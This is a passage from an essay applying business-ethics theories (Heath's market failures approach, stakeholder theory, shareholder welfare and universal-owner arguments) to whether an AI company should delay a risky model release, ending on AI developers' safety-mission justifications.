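Heath's best reply, in his 2007 paper, is that competition gives people only "highly specific exemptions" from morality. Markets need sellers to undercut each other, so a petrol station owner may ignore the harm to the rival across the road. They don't need companies to put strangers in mortal danger, so the ordinary duty not to do that still applies. This seems right, but it means that everyday morality forbids the release and the market failures approach only explains why business offers no exemption. Baily (2024), in *Reconciling Traditional Morality and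 the Morality of Competition*, goes further and denies that competition has a separate morality. Heath's comparison with sport has a similar limit. Sinnicks (2022), in *On the Analogy Between Business and Sport*, objects that a risk someone takes voluntarily is very different from one imposed on them. Unlike a boxer, most of the people an AI accident might kill never agreed to the risk.

Endörfer and Larue show that even a perfect market allows terrible harm. In their example, an apple grower starves because customers switch to a rival's new variety. This is not a market failure, because markets are supposed to work through changes in prices. (A worker whose job goes to a cheaper AI system is in a similar position.) Heath answers that competition does enough good overall to outweigh such harms, and that governments can redistribute money to the losers. Endörfer and Larue would repair the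 theory by adding side constraints, which are moral limits on pursuing a goal that must not be traded off against it. One of them forbids companies to exploit market failures that foreseeably put severe and unjustifiable burdens on third parties.

That constraint fits the release example better than efficiency does, because it doesn't let extra benefits to customers simply outweigh a severe burden on someone else. Endörfer and Larue want market activity to be justifiable to each person it affects, but they leave aside the hard question of whether to judge this before or after the outcome is known. Beforehand, many people might accept an added risk of 1 in 8 million in return for better technology. After the accident, nothing the company could offer would justify the release to the million people who have lost everything.

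### Rivals who ignore the rules

Heath admits that his rules are severe. In the 2014 book, as Endörfer and Larue quote it, he expects that any firm that began to follow them on its own would soon go out of business. He still insists that other people's misconduct "does not undo the obligation for everyone else". Competition can excuse breaking the rules but not justify it. The act is still wrong, but people blame the person who did it less because of the pressure they were under. Dermot Gleeson, a former chairman of the Irish bank AIB, described this kind of pressure in 2015, saying that if AIB had stopped lending during the property bubble, competitors would have served its customers within a week.

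The excuse is weak in the release example. Waiting would cost the company $10 billion, or 2% of its value, so it would survive unless its rivals kept the customers for good. Excuses also lose force as the harm grows. English law does not accept duress as a defence to murder, even when the killer acted under a threat of death, and this company faces only lost sales. Managers who argue that waiting would save no one, because a rival would release something equally dangerous anyway, need separate evidence for that claim.

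Another objection is that Heath derives his rules from a perfect market, and companies don't operate in one. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, argues that the rules therefore don't apply to real managers. This has some basis in economics, because when a market has several failures, fixing one can make the outcome worse if it was offsetting another. In Bennett's example, oil is too cheap because its price leaves out the damage to the climate. The cartel of oil-exporting countries raises the price, which is normally bad, but if the producers had virtuously refused to fix prices, people would have burned more oil.

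Heath replies, in a passage Bennett quotes, that doctors learn to think of horses, not zebras, when they hear hoofbeats. Pollution and price-fixing are almost always bad, so managers can safely avoid both. That is sensible advice for most industries, but AI may be an exception. An agreement among developers to slow down, already awkward for Friedman, brings Heath's rules into conflict, because one condemns restricting competition and another requires reducing the danger to outsiders. Asking what a perfect market would do cannot settle the conflict, since a perfect market would have neither problem. The developers could avoid the conflict by asking a legislature to impose the slowdown on all of them. This is lawful and consistent with Heath's fifth rule, but it depends on the legislature acting in time.

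### People who are not yet born

Some harms to future people fit the theory easily. If someone used a company's AI model to design a virus that stayed in circulation for a century, the people it infected in 2100 would be harmed by a sale they had no part in, so their illness would be an externality. The company would have no more right to profit from their illness than from anyone else's.

Pricing risks to future people is harder, because people who don't exist yet can't say what they would accept. Economists usually discount future costs. At 3% a year, a death valued at $14.2 million a hundred years from now counts as about $740,000 today, so a company relying on efficiency could impose roughly 19 times as much risk on people a century away as on the living. The approach also has a problem at its foundations. Heath justifies markets as a system of cooperation that can benefit everyone who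 takes part, but future people can't trade with us or do anything for us in return, so it isn't clear why a bargain among the living should protect them.

Extinction is the hardest case for the market failures approach, because the Pareto standard compares how well off people are under different arrangements and so cannot account for people who would never be born. Under that standard, an accident that killed everyone would count as about eight billion deaths, and the loss of all later generations would add only what living people would have paid to prevent it. Some philosophers accept this because they think nobody is wronged by never existing. But Anthropic's stated public benefit is the long-term benefit of humanity, so its directors could follow all of Heath's rules and still leave out most of the people their mission covers.

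## Stakeholder theory when everyone is at risk

In Heath's view, managers work for the shareholders but are limited in what they may do to everyone else. Stakeholder theory instead makes shareholders one of several groups that a company should serve. In the broadest sense, a stakeholder is anyone who can affect a company or be affected by it. This definition seems to suit a technology that could kill people who have never heard of its developer. But many theorists define stakeholders more narrowly, and strangers to the company are usually the first to be excluded.

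### Three versions of the theory

The management scholar R. Edward Freeman popularized stakeholder theory in his 1984 book *Strategic Management*. The book is largely advice to executives, who can't run a company well if they ignore the people able to help or hurt it. The word "stakeholder" plays on "stockholder". Orts and Strudler (2002) point out in *The Ethical and Environmental Limits of Stakeholder Theory* that it also has an older meaning, the neutral person who holds the money while other people bet.

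TheorizeIt's *Stakeholder theory*, an entry in an online guide to research theories, summarises the three versions of the theory that Thomas Donaldson and Lee Preston separated in 1995. The descriptive version describes a company as a place where many groups with different interests meet. The instrumental version concerns whether companies that look after these groups do better on ordinary measures such as profit. The moral version, which Donaldson and Preston called normative, holds that every stakeholder's interests are valuable in themselves, whether or not serving them is profitable. They thought the other two versions were based on it.

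The descriptive version contains no advice on the release example. It could accurately describe a company whose executives spend all week on investors, chip suppliers and big customers, and no time on strangers.

The instrumental version gives the same advice that a shareholder would give. *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance* (Bebchuk and Tallarita, 2021) shows this with the British Companies Act of 2006. The Act requires directors to consider employees, the community and the environment, but as a means of making the company succeed for its shareholders. The instrumental version and shareholder primacy both recommend kindness to a group if, and only if, it raises the long-run value of the shares. Like Jensen's single score, the instrumental version would count the million deaths in the release example only as a loss to the company. Only the moral version could protect the public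 better than shareholder primacy does, and that depends on whether the public counts as a stakeholder.

### Everyone the company affects

On Freeman's broad definition, everyone in the world is a stakeholder in the release example, because the accident could kill anyone. A farmer in Peru counts as much as a customer in California.

By the end of 2019, 32 American states had constituency statutes, which let directors consider groups other than shareholders. By Bebchuk and Tallarita's count, 31 of these laws name employees and customers, but only 13 name society in general and two name the environment. Fourteen also cover anyone or anything else the directors think relevant. Delaware, whose law governs most American public companies, has no such statute.

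Some questions about whose interests count are hard even without AI. If a company moves a factory abroad, destroying jobs in one town and creating them in another, should its directors weigh the new workers' gains against the old workers' losses? Should they consider a competitor's employees, residents of faraway countries, or future customers? Bebchuk and Tallarita found that supporters of stakeholder theory mostly leave such questions to the directors. In the release example, the company endangering people would then decide whether those people's interests count.

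In *Stakeholder Theory*, Phillips, Barney, Freeman and colleagues admit that the theory's boundaries "remain contentious". Robert Phillips, a business ethicist, had earlier argued for a narrow boundary in his own book. In his words, "If everyone is a stakeholder, then the term is empty".

The objection that stakeholder theory becomes empty if everyone is a stakeholder is reasonable when applied to pay and profits, because an employee of twenty years has a claim to share in a company's success that someone on another continent doesn't have. It is weaker when applied to danger. Nearly everyone thinks that a company must not poison people, and that duty still has meaning when it protects all eight billion of them.

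### People who take part

In *Stakeholder Theory and Organizational Ethics*, Phillips decides who counts as a stakeholder using the political philosopher John Rawls's principle of fair play, which holds that a group that accepts the benefits of people's cooperation owes something in return. A company accepts its employees' labour and its investors' money, so it owes them fair treatment. Phillips calls such people normative stakeholders. Activists who could damage the company are at most derivative stakeholders, whom managers should heed because of their possible effect on it and its normative stakeholders. Everyone else is a non-stakeholder, a category he thinks any useful theory must keep.

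Someone who has never used an AI model seems to be a non-stakeholder. Some of these people arguably qualify as stakeholders, since AI companies train their models on huge amounts of text that members of the public wrote. A company that trained on the soup recipes a woman posted online in 2009 has accepted a benefit from her. But Phillips also looks for a voluntary contribution to the common effort, and she was only sharing recipes. A person who has never written anything online has provided neither the benefit nor the voluntary contribution.

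The test doesn't exclude people merely for being foreign. An engineer at a Taiwanese chip factory takes part in the company's work, and so does a business customer in Lagos. The Peruvian farmer doesn't, unless he also buys or sells something in the chain. In practice, the test excludes more people in countries too poor to do much business with AI companies, although the accident could kill them just as easily.

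Phillips's theory can include such people indirectly, since managers have a reason to care about an outsider if the company's legitimate stakeholders do. Employees who worry about the public, like the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, could speak for the farmer. But his protection would depend on the consciences of people he has never met, and he would lose it if they changed jobs.

Orts and Strudler's notes include another proposal, by the Canadian business scholar Max Clarkson, which limits stakeholders to people with something at risk in the company. In the release example, the company is risking the lives of members of the public who never chose to take that risk. If a risk imposed by someone else counts as a stake, the test again includes everyone. If it doesn't, the test protects mainly people who chose to take the risk.

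### People whom managers notice

Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997), in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, sort stakeholders by power, legitimacy and urgency. Power is the ability to make the company do something it otherwise wouldn't. A legitimate claim is one that society regards as proper, and an urgent one is important and can't wait. They expect managers to give more attention to groups that have more of these attributes.

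A senator about to hold hearings on the new model has power and a legitimate, urgent claim. The people whom the accident might kill also have a legitimate and urgent claim, but hardly any power. Mitchell and colleagues call such groups dependent, because they need a powerful ally. One of their examples is the residents of the Alaskan coast after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989. Those residents could turn to American courts and politicians, but people abroad would have to rely on governments that may have little influence over an American company. And nobody can press an urgent claim about test results that the company hasn't published.

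This is a believable account of what managers notice, but it would be a perverse guide to whom they should protect. A criminal gang that had stolen the model and was threatening to publish it would have power and urgency, so it would score as highly as the million potential victims. People also tend to need protection most when they have the least power. Orts and Strudler doubt that the three attributes identify stakeholders at all, and think they mainly illustrate the flaws in broad versions of stakeholder theory.

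### People who do not exist yet

Future people have an even weaker claim under stakeholder theory than strangers or foreigners. They can't work for the company, buy from it, sue it or boycott it, so they have no power over it. They also fail Phillips's test, because the company has accepted nothing from them. He wants the parties to discuss what they owe one another, and people born in 2100 can't take part. Giving stakeholders seats on the board wouldn't solve this. Bebchuk and Tallarita ask who would elect a director to represent society's interest in slowing climate change. Somebody else would have to vote for future people and guess what they would want.

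The broad test has a deeper problem, because who gets born depends on exactly when their parents conceive them. Releasing a major AI model six months early would change who takes which job, who moves to which city and how late people stay up. Different couples would meet, and other couples would conceive a month later and have a different child. After several generations, there might be hardly anybody alive who would have existed if the company had waited.

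Take again the virus that someone designs with the company's model, and suppose that a woman catches it in 2100. The release made her ill. But without the release she would probably never have been born, so she can't say that the company left her worse off than she would otherwise have been. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. If affecting people means leaving them better or worse off, the release affects almost nobody born long after it, provided that their lives are worth living. (The problem doesn't arise for a baby born a month after the accident, whose parents had already conceived it.)

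Parfit did not conclude from this that a company may treat the people of 2100 however it likes, and few others do. One reply is that the virus harms the woman because illness is bad for her, whatever would have happened otherwise. Another is that the company should care whether the people of 2100 live well, whoever they turn out to be. The second reply seems sounder, because it still works when the harm can't be separated from the person's existence. But it means the company no longer owes the duty to anyone in particular, and being owed such a duty is what makes a person a stakeholder. Extinction is as hard for the broad test as it was for the Pareto standard, because people who are never born have no stake.

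### What a company owes to strangers

Orts and Strudler think stakeholder theory is a useful reminder that a company involves the economic interests of many people besides its shareholders, but they argue that it breaks down on matters that don't directly involve people inside the company or people who trade with it. Their example is nature. A salt marsh feels nothing and has no interests to list, yet they think a company can be wrong to destroy one even if no person loses by it. In a 2009 follow-up, *Putting a Stake in Stakeholder Theory*, they attribute much of the theory's appeal to its promise to settle how far a company's moral responsibilities extend.

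Like the salt marsh, the Peruvian farmer neither belongs to the company nor deals with it, though unlike the marsh he has a very strong interest in staying alive. If stakeholders are people with an economic stake, the theory covers him no more than it covers the marsh. If they are people with an interest in what the company does, he is a stakeholder, but so is everyone else.

Phillips has a good reply. He never claimed that stakeholder theory covers all of morality, and he points out that many duties exist independently of it. For instance, a company may have a duty not to harm the environment unnecessarily, although the environment isn't a stakeholder. The same reasoning applies to the farmer. The company owes every person, including him, a non-endangerment duty, which is the duty not to expose others to a serious risk of harm without adequate justification. Being a stakeholder adds to what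 the company owes someone. Similarly, parents owe their own children meals that they don't owe the children next door, but they may not endanger the children next door in order to provide them.

This combination is more convincing than stretching the word "stakeholder" to include everybody. But it makes the theory less important to the release example, because the duty that forbids the release comes from ordinary morality, as it did for Heath.

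### A list without a ranking

Even if the directors decide that everyone counts, they still have to choose. Suppose customers again gain $5 billion from early release, and the employees' shares also rise in value.

If the directors add up the dollars, the total favors release, as it did on the test of efficiency. If they give each group one vote, the result is three to one for release, with only the public against. But if they count each country's public as a separate group, the result is nearly 200 to three against. And if they give priority to whoever could lose most, they wait, because no investor or customer stands to lose as much as a life. Stakeholder theory does not specify which method to use.

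Some supporters of stakeholder theory, including the law professors Margaret Blair and Lynn Stout, reject any fixed rule for dividing the gains among groups. Blair and Stout see the board as a mediator among those groups. The Oxford economist Colin Mayer argues that business leaders often have to make hard choices without clear answers. He is right, and hospital managers do the same when they divide a budget between cancer treatment and hip replacements. Bebchuk and Tallarita reply that they object to the theory because its results depend on how directors use their discretion, not because it is difficult, so anyone who recommends it should look at what directors have actually done. This reasoning also applies to a public benefit corporation, whose directors have a legal duty to balance competing interests.

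### What executives did after promising

In August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, declared "a fundamental commitment to all of our stakeholders". Its previous statement of purpose had put shareholders first. The public companies whose chief executives signed the new statement were together worth more than $13 trillion.

Bebchuk and Tallarita wrote to 173 of the companies to ask who had approved the decision to sign. Of the 48 that gave a clear answer, 47 said it was the chief executive and not the board. Boards normally vote on major changes, so they infer that the executives didn't expect to change much. They also read the companies' governance guidelines. Of the 20 public companies whose chief executives sat on the Roundtable's board, ten amended their guidelines in the following year. Only S&P Global changed what it said about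 the company's purpose, and it presented concern for other stakeholders as a way of serving shareholders.

Most companies didn't reply, so the survey is weaker evidence than the guidelines. The innocent explanation from the Roundtable's president, Joshua Bolten, was that most signatories believed they already ran their companies this way. Some may have been right, but in that case the promise changed nothing. Fortune (2021) reported that Luigi Zingales, one of the two economists who argue for following investors' ethical preferences, called the statement "a marketing ploy with no real bite". *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?* (2022), a later study by the two researchers who ran the survey, looked for changes in a wider set of company documents. *Business Roundtable stakeholder statement ‘mostly for show’, says study* (Hinks, 2021) reported that it found few.

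Their stronger evidence comes from a study with Kobi Kastiel of how corporate leaders behaved in large sales of public companies to private equity firms between 2000 and 2019. The sales were in states whose constituency statutes let directors protect groups other than shareholders. Private equity buyers have strong reasons to cut costs, so workers were in obvious danger of losing their jobs. The companies' leaders negotiated high prices for shareholders, and often extra payments or continued employment for themselves. They almost never obtained limits on layoffs, and they generally got nothing for customers, suppliers, creditors or the environment. A few buyers promised to keep a headquarters in place or continue giving to local charities, but the people who would benefit had no right to enforce these promises.

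The explanation is that directors and chief executives hold shares and receive much of their pay in them, and that only shareholders can vote directors out.

The sales are an imperfect guide to AI. Losing a job is much less serious than losing a life, and an executive who tolerates layoffs might refuse to risk killing a million people. An AI accident could also kill the executive. On the other hand, the leaders in these deals got almost nothing for their workers, who were known to the company and easy to count, and strangers scattered around the world are easier to forget.

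It isn't clear that a legal duty to consider stakeholders would help. Bebchuk, Kastiel and Tallarita found no difference between rules that allow leaders to consider stakeholders and rules that require it, but that comparison probably rests on limited evidence. Connecticut, which once required it, made it optional in 2010.

Bebchuk and Tallarita want governments to protect the public through regulation and taxes, and they worry that executives' promises to consider everyone's interests make this less likely. A legislator who believes an AI company already does so has less reason to pass a law requiring six months of testing. Mayer expects better norms to develop once the law obliges directors to consider everyone, but the most recent deals in the study showed no sign of this.

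### Release now or wait

A company that applied Phillips's test alone would find that investors, employees and customers all gain from releasing the model now. Only duties from outside the theory would count against release. A company that used the broad test would count everybody as a stakeholder, and most people would then probably choose to delay release. Investors would lose a small part of their shares' value and customers would wait six months, while the people at risk could lose everything. That judgement seems right, but the directors would have to rank these interests themselves because the broad test doesn't.

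The theory is more useful for deciding whom to consult. Phillips's idea of testing obligations by discussion would give the company a reason to publish its estimate of the risk and hear objections before the release. The company could put the question to panels of ordinary people in several countries. The panelists couldn't consent on behalf of eight billion others, but one who owns no shares might ask why $10 billion is worth any deaths at all, and the directors would have to answer.

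Consultation would also include people with a strong reason to want the model released early. Suppose releasing it now would speed up work on a cancer drug and save 2,000 patients, while the accident would be expected to kill 1,000 people. The patients are stakeholders as much as the farmer is, and a company that simply counted lives would release the model. If the company may not endanger strangers even to save a larger number of other people, the reason has to do with the difference between killing people and failing to save them, not with stakeholder status, which both groups have.

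## What diversified owners and shareholders with values would want

Friedman put shareholders first and assumed that they generally want money. Two later arguments agree that managers work for the shareholders but dispute what the shareholders want. The first is that most shareholders care about more than money and would not personally poison a river to save a few dollars. The second applies even to selfish shareholders, because someone who owns part of every company loses money when one company damages the others. If either argument is right, a manager who recklessly endangers the public is also disloyal to the shareholders.

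### Shareholders with consciences

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, economists at Harvard and Chicago, argue that managers should serve shareholders' welfare, meaning everything shareholders care about, including ethical and social concerns, rather than the market value of their shares. People already pay extra for electric cars and fair-trade coffee. If someone would spend $100 of their own money to prevent $120 of pollution damage, Hart and Zingales see no reason that person wouldn't want a company they partly own to do the same.

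Friedman would have told that person to take the profit and spend it on a good cause. Hart and Zingales agree when it comes to charity, because a shareholder can donate as easily as a company can. But profit and harm often come from the same act. Their example is Walmart selling high-capacity magazines like those used in mass killings. Shareholders could give their dividends to gun-control campaigns, but it might well be more effective for Walmart to stop selling the magazines. The release example is more extreme, because avoiding the accident costs $10 billion but no amount of money would undo it.

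Hart and Zingales (2022), in *The New Corporate Governance*, also answered Friedman's complaint that executives who give up profit are taxing the shareholders. Delaying the model's release loses money for the shareholders who wanted it, but releasing the model involves others in a danger they wanted no part in, so either choice goes against some shareholders' wishes.

However, this argument overlooks that shareholders who care about lives in general don't need to undo the same harm, because they can save lives elsewhere. Charity evaluators estimate that the best health programmes in poor countries save a life for roughly $5,000. Even at $100,000 a life, $10 billion would save 100,000 people, a hundred times the expected toll of the accident. Someone who cares only about the number of lives saved should therefore vote to release the model and give the profit away.

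One reply is that few shareholders would give the money away. A better reply, which the cancer-drug case raised, is that saving some people may not entitle a company to endanger others. But that reply relies on a duty to the people at risk, and shareholder welfare includes such a duty only if the shareholders believe in it.

### Putting the release to a vote

Hart and Zingales want managers to find out what shareholders care about by holding shareholder votes. Their 2022 paper gives each shareholder a weight between 0 and 1 for other people's welfare, so that someone with a weight of 0.1 values a stranger's gain of one dollar at ten cents. In their example, the retailer Costco could stop giving antibiotics to chickens, which would cost it 120 and save the public 180 by slowing the spread of resistant bacteria.

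If three people own Costco equally, each loses 40 by stopping. Everyone else gains 100 on balance, the public's 180 minus the 80 that the other two owners lose. A shareholder therefore votes to stop if they give others' gains and losses more than 0.4 times the weight of their own. With 100 equal owners, each loses only 1.2, and a weight of about 0.02 is enough.

The same formula can be applied to the release example, in a company worth $1.5 trillion. Waiting costs the shareholders $10 billion and prevents $14.2 billion of expected harm. (This leaves out what they would themselves lose in the accident, which would make waiting slightly more attractive.)

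| Holding | Cost of waiting to that shareholder | Weight on others needed to vote for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 shares at $83 each | $55 | almost zero |
| 1% of the company | $100 million | 0.02 |
| 10% of the company | $1 billion | 0.19 |
| The whole company | $10 billion | 0.70 |

Small shareholders should vote to wait if they care about strangers at all, while a founder with a large stake should do so only if they care a good deal. This is encouraging for the million people at risk, because millions of small savers own most large companies, usually through funds.

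However, the result depends on an assumption that Hart and Zingales changed between their two papers. In 2017 they assumed that shareholders feel responsible only for a part of the harm proportional to their holding. On that assumption everyone in the table, including the person with 100 shares, needs a weight of 0.70. So the outcome depends on whether that person thinks the vote is about a million lives or a 180-millionth of them.

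Shareholder votes don't settle how much profit shareholders would give up for their values. In 2021, a proposal on plastic pollution won 81% of the vote at DuPont, and one on climate lobbying won 64% at ExxonMobil. But both were requests for information, which cost the companies little. Fund managers also cast many of the votes, and Hart and Zingales say these managers almost universally see it as their duty to vote for whatever maximises value.

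Even an ideal vote gives outsiders limited protection. In the model, shareholders vote only for what is efficient, so even a perfectly altruistic shareholder would choose the $10 billion if the added chance of the accident were 1 in 2,000. Hart and Zingales accept that if shareholders don't care about strangers, a vote will produce the result Friedman recommended. The people at risk can't vote unless they own shares.

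A company also can't hold a ballot every time it finishes a model, partly because shareholders would need to see test results that it wants to keep from its rivals. Hart and Zingales suggest votes on broad policy instead. They also imagine index funds with published voting rules, such as a "light green" fund that supports any climate proposal costing up to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide and a "dark green" one that goes up to $200. A similar fund for AI policy could vote for delay whenever it costs less than a stated amount per expected death avoided. Waiting in the release example costs $10 million per expected death avoided, so a fund using the official American figure of $14.2 million would vote to wait.

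### Owning the whole market

The second argument applies even to shareholders who care only about their own returns. A universal owner is an investor, such as a pension or index fund, that holds a share of nearly the whole market and so bears the costs companies impose on one another. James Hawley and Andrew Williams popularised the idea around 2000, and others have since applied it to climate change.

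Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, gives an example with BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager. Suppose BlackRock forced Exxon and Chevron to cut their emissions by 40%, and their share prices fell by 20%. Its funds would lose $6.3 billion on the two companies but avoid an estimated $9.7 billion of damage to their other holdings, based on a standard climate model. Condon admits that this is a simplification, but on these numbers an investor who cared only about money would make the oil companies less profitable.

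Gordon (2022) argues in *Systematic Stewardship* that fund managers should support proposals that make events that hit the entire economy less likely. Investors can protect themselves from one company's bad luck by owning many companies, but that doesn't protect them from these events. Avoiding them would also help workers and customers.

Now suppose the accident in the release example would cut the value of the world's shares by $20 trillion, including those of the company itself. For diversified owners as a group, the sum is:

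$10 billion − (0.001 × $20 trillion) = −$10 billion

A fund that owned 1% of everything would gain $100 million from the early release and lose $200 million on average from the added risk. It should vote to wait, although a shareholder who owned only the AI company should vote for release. On these numbers, the fund would wait until the chance of the accident fell below 1 in 2,000, while the government analyst would wait only until it fell below 1 in 1,400.

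The $10 billion gain may also be too high. A universal owner holds shares in other AI developers too, so if the company wins its early customers from them, their losses would offset much of the owner's gain. But the owner also holds shares in the companies that would use the model, so it would share in their gains from having it six months early. Which effect is bigger depends on whether the model does something new.

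### Damage that share prices miss

The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the accident would cut share values by $20 trillion. If the loss were less than $10 trillion, the early release would earn diversified owners more than they would expect to lose from a 1-in-1,000 chance of the accident, even though the accident would still kill a million people.

Large numbers of deaths don't reliably keep share prices down. Stock markets crashed in early 2020 as Covid-19 spread, but by August, when the official global death toll was nearly 800,000, the S&P 500 was at a record high. Governments had spent enormous sums supporting their economies, so this doesn't prove that investors would ignore an AI accident, but anyone who expects share prices to protect the public has to explain why the next disaster would be different.

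How much an accident hurts diversified owners also depends on where the victims live. *The Limits of Portfolio Primacy* (Tallarita 2023), which examines whether index funds would fight climate change out of self-interest, breaks down by region the revenues of the companies in BlackRock's 30 largest exchange-traded funds. India, Africa, the Middle East and Latin America have 52% of the world's people but provide 8% of those revenues. An accident in New York would therefore hurt the funds far more than one that killed as many people in Lagos. The Peruvian farmer, if he works for himself and sells at the local market, could die without affecting any share price.

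Tallarita adds that large companies can often protect themselves without protecting anyone else. A company can move its offices away from a rising sea and leave its neighbours exposed to flooding. Similarly, a bank could spend heavily to defend itself against AI-assisted hackers while its customers' home computers stayed vulnerable. Its owners would then have less reason to care whether developers released models that help hackers.

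Universal owners can also want things that are bad for the public. Condon warns that the same investors who gain when companies stop polluting one another's property also gain when companies stop competing and raise prices. An agreement among AI developers to slow down, which already brought two of Heath's rules into conflict, would prevent some harm to other companies but also reduce some competition. Condon also doubts that a few giant asset managers, whom no voter chose, should be regulating the economy.

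Harm in the distant future counts for even less. Tallarita considers a fund that owns 1% of the global economy and could help bring about $1 trillion of benefits in 2150. If it discounted the future at 2% a year, close to what many experts recommend for climate policy, it would spend up to $809 million today. At 7%, roughly the stock market's rate, it would spend no more than $2 million.

### When no investor is left to collect

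Extinction would be the worst outcome for a universal owner, but the financial argument applies to it oddly. Suppose the 1-in-1,000 chance is a chance that everyone dies. The world's shares are worth well over $100 trillion, so the expected loss is more than $100 billion, and a fund that made this calculation would vote to wait.

But money is useful to the fund's investors only if they are alive, and in every future where they are, the early release has made them slightly richer. A fund manager is in a similar position, because clients judge managers by their returns, and after an extinction no clients would be left to judge them. The investors have an overwhelming reason to object, since they and their children would die, but that reason isn't financial and belongs to the argument about shareholder welfare.

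Market prices are a poor warning of extinction because nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die, although investors can profit from betting on a company's collapse. In 2023 Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at interest rates instead. People who expect to die soon have little reason to save, so borrowers would have to offer them higher rates. Since long-term rates were low, the three concluded that markets did not expect either a disaster or an economic boom from advanced AI within the next few decades.

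They recognised a weakness in the method. People who expect AI to make them rich also have less reason to save, so high interest rates could reflect either fear or optimism among investors. A single added risk of 1 in 1,000 would also be far too small to notice among everything else that moves interest rates, so a board can't take calm markets as evidence that its own model is safe.

### Managers caught between duties

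Even when a universal owner would gain from caution, its manager may have little financial reason to push for it. Suppose a fund worth $1 trillion owns 1% of the world's shares, and stopping the release would make its investors $100 million better off on average, or 0.01% of their money. A manager charging 0.05% a year would collect about $50,000 more in annual fees, which is less than it would cost to hire people who could understand the company's safety tests.

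The same manager usually runs other funds that would lose from the same vote. Suppose one is a $100 billion technology fund with a tenth of its money in the AI company. It would gain about $67 million from the early release. Assuming the accident would wipe out the AI company and cut other shares by about a fifth, the added risk would cost the fund about $27 million on average. The manager can't vote for what is best for both sets of clients. Tallarita found a similar conflict in climate policy, where many of the big index managers' funds would lose money if Exxon cut production for the good of the market. Tallarita's *Fiduciary Deadlock* extends the problem to company directors and controlling shareholders, who owe duties to people with opposing interests.

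Lawyers disagree about whether directors should look beyond their own company. Gordon's reply to two critics, *Systematic Stewardship* (2023), argues that the traditional focus on a single firm doesn't account for how far law and practice have already moved beyond it. But in 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed a suit by James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder who argued that the company's directors had wronged diversified investors by putting Meta's own value ahead of the wider economy.

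The ruling leaves directors free to consider such investors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) explains that the business judgment rule, under which courts don't second-guess honest and informed decisions, would protect directors who do. A company could also write a duty to diversified investors into its rules. Without such a rule, a board may delay a dangerous model for the sake of its universal owners, but those owners can't force it to.

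### What shareholders have asked for

American shareholders can put proposals to a vote at a company's annual meeting, and some have done so at the large technology companies that build or finance AI. In 2024, proposals asking Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation each won less than a fifth of the votes.

These results understate support among other shareholders, because founders control so many of the votes. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60% of Meta's votes, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin control just over half of Alphabet's. If everyone votes, a proposal that gets a fifth of the total at Meta has the support of about half the votes that Zuckerberg doesn't control, and it would fail even with all of them. Anthropic's public shareholders are in the same position, because a single share held for its seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the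 vote on most matters (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

Founder control weakens both arguments for caution. A founder typically has most of his wealth in one company, so he is the opposite of a universal owner. He also has much more to lose from a delay than a small shareholder, so he needs a stronger conscience to vote for one. Founder control can protect the public if the founder has that conscience. Hart and Zingales mention it as one defence against amoral drift, the tendency of a company with social aims to slide towards pure profit-seeking under market pressure. But the public then depends on one person or a handful of people, whatever millions of diversified owners would prefer.

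Neither Microsoft nor Amazon has a founder with a majority of the votes, so diversified investors could win shareholder votes at either company. SOC Investment Group, which works with union pension funds, acknowledges on its page *Artificial Intelligence* that the technology may pose "significant, and perhaps existential, risks to society". Yet its proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle are about whether spending on AI will pay off. In its proposal for Amazon's 2027 meeting, the group pointed to about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 and asked how much revenue the company needs to justify it (SOC Investment Group, 2026).

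Other investors have raised harms to outsiders, though mostly ones that are already visible. García Villarejo (2026) reports in *La IA abre un nuevo frente climático para las grandes tecnológicas* that in May 2026 shareholders wanted Amazon, Meta and Alphabet to explain how they would keep their climate promises while their data centres used ever more electricity. A month later, investors managing $1.15 trillion pressed Alphabet to explain how it monitors what governments do with its cloud and AI services, according to Nolan (2026) in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*. Better answers might do some good, but they would not have delayed a dangerous model.

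Universal owners are aware of risks to the economy as a whole. ICCR (2025), a coalition of religious and other investors, urges pension funds and other asset owners to make their managers consider such risks across the entire portfolio. Its guide opens with the examples of climate change, income inequality and unequal healthcare. Those problems have decades of data and campaigning behind them, but an investor worried about an AI accident has few numbers beyond those the developers choose to publish.

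Investors who want to raise the subject may soon find it harder. Shareholder proposals are normally only advisory, and companies can already ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to let them leave out proposals that concern "ordinary business". That exclusion kept the Walmart proposal off the ballot, and a company could argue that deciding when to release a model is ordinary business too. In 2026 the SEC proposed abolishing the rule that requires companies to include shareholders' proposals on the ballot. *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals* (Mr. CorpGov, 2026) describes a campaign by the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, to get companies to voluntarily preserve shareholders' right to have their proposals included. Microsoft has agreed to preserve it through 2027.

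## The argument that a safety mission justifies building dangerous AI

The views so far treat the danger as an accepted byproduct of business. The leading AI developers also argue that taking it on is justified because powerful AI is coming whoever builds it, so careful people should lead its development, and because the benefits will be vast. If they are right, a company that refused to build dangerous AI might leave the public in more danger.

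### The companies' own versions

Altman made the argument before OpenAI existed. In a May 2015 email to Musk, which later became public in court, he doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "someone other than Google" should do it first. Google had bought DeepMind the year before.

Amodei and others who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. In an early statement, the company wrote that AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution, but "we aren't confident it will go well". In its constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic calls its strategy "a calculated bet" that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for some of the most advanced developers to focus on safety.

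Amodei (2026) gives the fullest version of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He expected Anthropic to publish its safety techniques, win staff and customers by behaving responsibly, and so push rivals to match it. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it could make the overall risk from AI lower than if Anthropic didn't exist.

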